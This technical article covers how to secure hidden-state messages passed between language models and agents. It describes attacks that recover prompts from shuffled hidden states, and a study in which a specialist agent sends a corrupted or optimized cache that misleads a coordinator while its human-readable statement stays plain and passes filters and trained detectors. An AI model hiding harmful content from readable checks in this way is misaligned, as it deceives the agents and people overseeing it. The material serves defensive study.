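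In 2016, Abadi and Andersen trained neural networks to hide messages from an opposing network. One network, Alice, combines a message with a key, and a second, Bob, uses the same key to recover the message. A third, Eve, receives Alice's output without the key and learns to reconstruct the message. Alice and Bob learn to communicate accurately while keeping Eve's reconstructions close to guesswork. The key is an input separate from the networks' weights, so Alice and Bob can use a new key for every message without retraining.

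Abadi and Andersen also trained new versions of Eve against the finished Alice and Bob. This is a stronger test than trying a mismatched decoder, because the attacker can learn from examples. But it covers only one type of attacker, and resisting a trained network doesn't guarantee security against a mathematical attack. Okatan and colleagues didn't use an opponent to train their networks or to test them afterwards.

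### Incompatibility by default

The failure of zero-shot cross-decoding shows that separately trained networks are incompatible by default. Someone who uses another model's decoder without further work will get nonsense. This can be useful, for example when software sends a representation to the wrong copying network, because the garbled output makes the mistake obvious.

Secrecy is a much stronger property. The usual standard requires that an attacker who can choose messages and see their encrypted forms still cannot tell which of two messages a new transmission contains. The copying network fails this test even if the attacker has no adapter. Its encoder always produces the same vectors for the same message, so the attacker can request the representations of both messages and see which matches the transmission.

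## Restricting who can read a message and proving where it came from

Ordinary cryptography can protect a hidden representation as well as it protects a file, because software has to turn the vectors into bytes before sending them. This protection works whether or not another model could decode the vectors. A channel between two models may have to meet four goals, and no single tool meets them all.

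| Goal | Tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: outsiders cannot read the message | Encryption | Someone may alter or resend the message |
| Unaltered content: the receiver notices any change | Integrity tag | Anyone who holds the key can tag anything |
| Origin: the receiver can establish who sent the message, or which software produced it | Signature for the sender, hardware attestation for the software | The sender may be mistaken, or an attacker may control it |
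| Truthful content | None of these | The receiver needs independent evidence |

The sender makes an integrity tag by computing a short code from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the computation with the same key and compares the results. Because either party could have made the tag, it can't prove to a third party who sent the message. The sender makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

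Okatan and colleagues recommend six safeguards for their copying network: adding an integrity tag, using quantization or noise, retraining periodically, guarding the weights, limiting queries and keeping logs. Other researchers have tried to hide vectors by shuffling or rotating them. Most of these measures make an attack harder but do not encrypt anything.

### Secret shuffles and rotations

If two parties share a secret shuffle of the coordinates, the receiver can undo it exactly, with no loss of accuracy. A secret rotation can also be undone, with only a small rounding error. Either one prevents an outsider from reading intercepted vectors by putting them directly into a stolen decoder.

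An attacker who knows the original vectors behind some messages can work out either a fixed shuffle or a fixed rotation. One known vector is enough to reveal the shuffle if all its numbers differ, because the attacker can see where each number went. Working out the rotation takes about as many known vectors as there are dimensions, as Kurilenko's test showed.

The best evidence on shuffles comes from private inference, in which a user wants a rented server to run a language model without learning the prompt. Some schemes let the server see hidden states only in shuffled order. The number of possible orders for a vector of 4,096 numbers has more than 13,000 digits, and the designers relied on this for security. *CENTAUR* (2024), which describes one such scheme, stated that no existing work had broken shuffled transformer states.

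In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) broke that scheme and two others. Like SIPIT, their attack uses the model's weights to recover a text one token at a time, by comparing the states of candidate tokens with the intercepted vectors. It adds one step, sorting the numbers in every vector by size before comparing the vectors.

Sorting defeats the shuffle because a shuffle moves numbers without changing them. Both (3, −1, 2) and its shuffled version (2, 3, −1) become (−1, 2, 3) when sorted. The attack also works if the scheme shuffles the order of the tokens, because each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Only the first token's vector can therefore match the state of a one-token text. The attacker sets that vector aside and looks for the second token's vector among the rest.

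The attacker accepts the nearest match instead of an exact one because two machines rarely compute identical states. The attacker also uses a language model to try likely tokens first, which cuts the average search to about 100 candidates per position and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts without error, depending on the model and layer, with both kinds of shuffle in place.

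Two of the schemes withhold the token embedding table from the server, but this doesn't protect them, because many models use the same table to score output tokens, so the server still has a shuffled copy.

A new rotation for every message would prevent an attacker from combining known pairs from different messages. But a rotation keeps each vector's length and the angles between vectors, so someone with the encoder's weights could still guess a text, encode it, and check whether the lengths and angles match. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) instead mixes the vectors of different tokens, sending U = AH, where H contains the hidden states and A is a secret matrix. If hidden states were normally distributed, infinitely many combinations of A and H would produce the same U, and an observer could not tell which was right. The paper acknowledges that hidden states from real text have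 more structure than a normal distribution, and tests the scheme against attack networks with about 60 million weights.

### Noise and quantization

Thomas and colleagues also measured how well two defenses protect a Gemma model with two billion weights. They added noise to the token embeddings and quantized its weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. The middle columns give the Rouge-L score of the recovered text, where 100 means perfect recovery. The last column gives the model's score on a general benchmark relative to the unmodified model.

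| Change | Recovery, not shuffled | Recovery, shuffled both ways | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 93 | 7 | 101.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 91 | 1 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 93 | 19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 89 | 73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 88 | 71 | 92.2% |

(Scores slightly above 100% are random variation.)

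Noise alone is a poor defense. The larger amount of noise ruined the model but still left the text almost fully readable. A little noise combined with shuffling stopped this attack without visibly harming the model's performance, but Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might succeed. Their published paper proposes a different defense called Cascade, which splits a prompt's tokens among several parties. *Hidden No More* reports that Cascade resists both the new attack and earlier ones.

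Noise also degrades a message between two models about as much for the intended receiver as for an outsider with a good adapter. If the sender repeats a message with fresh noise each time, an outsider who averages 100 copies can reduce the noise to a tenth.

Quantizing the message itself has little effect on accuracy, at least at 8 bits. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) rounded the caches passed between four copies of Qwen3-4B to 8-bit numbers, and accuracy on grade-school math was 93.0%, versus 92.4% without rounding. Rounding also hides little, because if the receiver can still do the task, the rounded cache still contains what an attacker wants. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating last-layer states as no less sensitive than the text that produced them.

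### Retraining, query limits and guarded weights

Retraining the models from a new secret seed makes an outsider's adapter useless and can be done without losing accuracy. But if the two codes differ by an affine map, an outsider could fit a new adapter from about fourteen known messages, so the parties would have to retrain very often. Okatan and colleagues also suggest retraining only some layers, which is riskier because fine-tuned models tend to keep their old coordinates.

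The paper compares retraining to forward secrecy, the property that stealing today's key doesn't expose earlier messages. The comparison holds only if both parties delete the old weights. They also need a secure way to deliver the new weights, which take up about 28 megabytes for the copying network at four bytes per weight, compared with 32 random bytes for a new encryption key.

Query limits slow down an outsider who can run the encoder on chosen messages. They don't affect accuracy, but they restrict honest users too. Attackers can get around them by using known messages from other sources or by pooling their results. Attackers may also need few advantages to succeed. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, attacked systems in which several computers each run part of a model. Two of their attacks recovered prompts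 with over 90% accuracy, and a third typically exceeded 50% under much stricter conditions.

If the weights serve as the key, they must stay secret. Protecting them does not reduce accuracy, but a single leak from either device defeats the protection.

### Encrypting first, then tagging

A sound design encrypts the bytes and then computes a tag over the result. It takes six steps.

1. The sender writes the vectors as bytes, in an agreed order and number format.
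2. It encrypts the bytes with a secret key and a nonce, a value that it never uses twice with the same key. The result is the ciphertext.
3. It writes a header that names the sender, recipient, model version, layer, number format and size of the message, and adds a counter that rises by one with each message.
4. It computes the tag with a second key:

   tag = MAC(key₂, header ‖ nonce ‖ ciphertext)

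   where MAC (message authentication code) is a function such as HMAC-SHA256 and ‖ means joining the bytes.
5. The receiver recomputes the tag, compares it with the one it received, and checks that the header describes what it expects and that the counter is new.
6. Only then does it decrypt the message and pass the vectors to the model.

Each header field prevents a particular misuse of a genuine message. If the header omitted the layer, an attacker could relabel a vector from layer 20 so that the receiver inserts it at layer 12. If it omitted the number format, the receiver could misread every value. For example, the two bytes 3F80 (in hexadecimal) represent 1 in bfloat16 but 1.875 in float16. Naming the recipient prevents someone from redirecting the message to another agent, and the counter prevents replay (sending an old message again).

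If even one bit changes, the tag fails to verify, except with negligible probability. Small numerical differences between machines don't affect this check, because the receiver checks the bytes it received and doesn't recompute the vectors. Any rounding or lossy compression has to happen before step 2.

#### Why not tag the original text

Okatan and colleagues advise attaching the tag to the plaintext, the message before encoding. This has four drawbacks.

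- The copying network makes mistakes, so a tag on the plaintext would reject 8% to 14% of honest messages.
- The receiver has to run untrusted vectors through its decoder before it can check anything.
- The tag doesn't cover the vectors. Two different sets of vectors that decode to the same text would both pass, even if another part of the system uses the vectors directly.
- A signature on the plaintext, sent openly, lets outsiders test guesses. Anyone with the public key can check whether the message was "landing approved".

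A plaintext tag does have the advantage of detecting decoding errors. A sender who wants this can put a checksum of the text inside the encrypted message.

The order of encryption and tagging matters even without neural networks. In 2000, Bellare and Namprempre proved that encrypting first and then tagging the ciphertext keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect changes, provided the cipher and the tag are secure. The other orders don't guarantee this in general. If a receiver decrypts before checking the tag, its error messages or response times can reveal something about the plaintext, and attackers have used this to read web traffic. Programmers rarely need to combine the two steps themselves, because standard methods such as AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypt and tag in one operation, with a tag that also covers an unencrypted header.

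#### Signatures and current official advice

A signature is worth adding if somebody may later dispute who sent a message. A large quantum computer would break older signature standards such as ECDSA. NIST, the US standards agency, approved two replacements in 2024: ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

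NIST has encouraged organizations to start moving to the new standards as soon as possible. It intends ML-DSA as the main signature standard and SLH-DSA, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable. ML-DSA is therefore a reasonable default. Messages whose signatures must stay valid for decades could also carry an SLH-DSA signature. An ML-DSA signature adds a few kilobytes and an SLH-DSA signature somewhat more, which is little compared with a message of several megabytes.

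### Establishing which model computed a vector

A tag shows that a key holder approved certain bytes. The key holder could have tagged random numbers or a cheaper model's output, and written any model name in the header. Showing that a particular model computed the vector takes a different kind of evidence.

#### Recomputing the activations

A checker that has the model and its input can repeat the calculation and compare the results. An ordinary cryptographic hash doesn't work for this comparison, because even a tiny rounding difference changes it completely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a hash that tolerates such differences, designed so that customers can check whether a company ran the promised language model.

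For every 32 new tokens, the company records the 128 largest values in a last-layer state, with their positions. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the states. The checker then processes the whole text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares its own values with the record.

Large values work best because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. In one test, 99.2% of exponents matched exactly among the 64 largest values, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. The checker rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

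| What differed between the company and the checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention calculation | At most 28 |
| A short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at such results. Even if they had chosen the limits beforehand, zero errors on 400 prompts would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. They say the method has trouble with slight fine-tuning and small changes to the prompt. It also can't detect a company that writes the answer with a small model and uses the large model only to process the finished text.

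The method has two gaps as a check on hidden messages. Someone could alter the other 3,968 values in a vector without affecting the record, so the message still needs an ordinary tag. The checker also needs the sender's input, so the method is unsuitable when that input must stay private. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the calculation was correct without revealing the input, but Ong and colleagues report that one such system took 986 seconds to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

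#### Fingerprints

SeedPrints (Tong and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses the preferences that a model has from its starting weights. As Li and colleagues describe it, the tester averages each of two models' outputs over many inputs, finds the output positions that each model favors, and tests whether the two models' preferences are related. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that they could also tell models apart by their writing, even when the models had learned from exactly the same data, and that a different seed could be enough to make the writing distinguishable.

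Fingerprints can help settle whether one company's model descends from another's. They are unsuitable for authenticating a message, because they draw on many outputs and a stolen copy has the same fingerprint as the original. The traces that Truong and Phan found after aligning small networks also relied on many samples, since each came from an average over many images.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors support attestation, which means they can run a program in protected memory and sign a statement identifying the code and weights that were loaded. If the program creates its own signing key and the statement includes the matching public key, the receiver can use that public key to check that each signed message came from the program. Nobody repeats the calculation, so rounding differences don't matter and the input stays private.

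The receiver has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The 2025 TEE.fail attack used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected programs, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attested program can also process false input.

### Caches that disagree with the visible message

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied a team of agents in which each specialist holds part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist writes a short statement that people can read and passes its key-value cache to a coordinator, which gives the final answer. An attacker can therefore change the cache without changing the statement.

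The experiments used Qwen3-4B and 65 questions. When all the specialists were honest, answers were exactly correct 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text messages, a difference that could be due to chance. In the attack experiments, one specialist's cache was corrupted for each question. Accuracy in these experiments was 32.3% without an attack.

| Attack on one specialist | Accuracy | After filtering by visible statements | Attacks caught by a check on vector size |
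|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the cache replaced with random values | 0% | 15.4% | 65 of 65 |
| Part of the cache multiplied by 8 | 0% | 13.8% | 65 of 65 |
| Part of the cache optimized to mislead, at normal size | 7.7% | – | 0 of 65 |
| False statement and matching cache | 23.1% | 20.0% | – |

The filter checked the visible statements, so it couldn't detect corrupted caches. When the dishonest specialists made false statements, it removed 33 of the 65, along with 89 of the 188 honest specialists. The size check restored accuracy after the two crude attacks but completely failed to detect the optimized attack, which requires the coordinator's weights. A trained detector caught none of the 65 dishonest specialists once the attacker optimized against it, and it left accuracy lower than removing specialists at random did.

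An integrity tag was much better at detecting changes in transit. Brito and Baquero computed an HMAC-SHA256 tag over the specialist's identity, session, model, visible statement, cache format and a hash of the cache. The check accepted all 774 unaltered messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. This test compared recorded descriptions of the caches because the stored records lacked the full caches. A separate test on real data detected a change to a single value.

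After a failed check, ignoring the affected specialist gave 33.8% accuracy, while using only its visible statement gave 18.5%. On 100 questions from another dataset, the two responses did about equally well (45% and 46%).

The tag does not protect against a specialist that corrupts its own cache and then tags it correctly. All four attacks in the table would pass the tag check if the specialist carried them out.

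#### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu try to close this gap by hiding a mark in the cache. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, and the sender slightly raises or lowers each selected number in a pattern that also depends on the secret key. The checker measures how well the cache matches the pattern and accepts it if the score exceeds 0.01. In 1,500 transfers, genuine caches scored at least 0.291 with the right secret key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one.

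They report 100% detection under every attack, but what they detect is the mark, and finding the mark means accepting the cache.

| Change to the cache | Accuracy on math problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 0.307 |
| Strong random changes | 1.0% | 0.036 |
| A harmful direction worked out in advance | 1.4% | 0.302 |

The altered caches pass under Beheshti and Xu's rule. A stricter limit would catch the random changes but not the harmful direction, whose average score lies within the range for genuine caches. They also identify which layers an attacker changed, but by comparing each altered cache with its clean original, which a receiver wouldn't have.

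The mark is more useful for finding an agent that ignores its input. The cache grows as it moves along the chain, so an earlier agent's mark should remain at the end. When the second agent discarded the first agent's work, the first agent's mark appeared in only 3 of 500 caches, compared with all 500 normally. The mark does not expose an agent that keeps the earlier cache and adds harmful content with a valid mark.

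### A design for two agents

Suppose two organizations each run an agent, and one agent must send the other hidden states computed from private documents. The states cover 1,000 tokens and take up about 8 megabytes. The organizations trust each other with the content, but they don't trust the network or the company that relays the messages with it.

1. They fix the model versions, layer, number format and adapter in a written configuration, and both programs compute its hash.
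2. The agents prove their identities with signatures and agree on fresh encryption keys for the session. The standard protocol TLS 1.3 does this, and current versions of common software can add ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys.
3. The sender rounds the states to the agreed format and pads the message to one of a few fixed sizes, because encryption doesn't hide length.
4. It encrypts and tags the message with AES-GCM, using the header described above and the configuration hash. This adds a few hundred bytes and takes milliseconds on a modern processor.
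5. The receiver checks the tag, header and counter, decrypts the message, and rejects vectors of the wrong size or with invalid numbers. If a check fails, it discards the message and asks for a new one.
6. Both sides store hidden states as carefully as the documents themselves, and delete them after use. Their logs contain headers and tags but no vectors.
7. If the receiver has to know which model produced the states, the sender runs it on attested hardware and keeps the signing key there.
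8. For important answers, the receiver asks for supporting passages from the documents and checks them, because none of the other steps can show that the content is true.

The two models can use any adapter that works, even a public one, because this design does not rely on their being unable to read other models' states.

| Test before use | Result to require |
|---|---|
| Change one bit in the header, nonce, ciphertext and tag in turn | The receiver rejects the message before decrypting it |
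| Resend an old message, redirect one to another agent, or relabel its layer | The receiver rejects it |
| Restart both programs during a session | No nonce or counter repeats under the same key |
| Send the same states many times | Every ciphertext is different |
| Send honest messages between all the machines in use | The receiver rejects none |
| Give a tester everything the relay company can see, plus logs and backups | The tester recovers no text |
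| Tag random, enlarged and optimized states with the real key | The checks on important answers catch the damage |
| Send valid states from a different document | The answer changes, which shows that the receiver uses the message |
| Block the channel | The receiver stops or switches to encrypted text, and never accepts untagged states |
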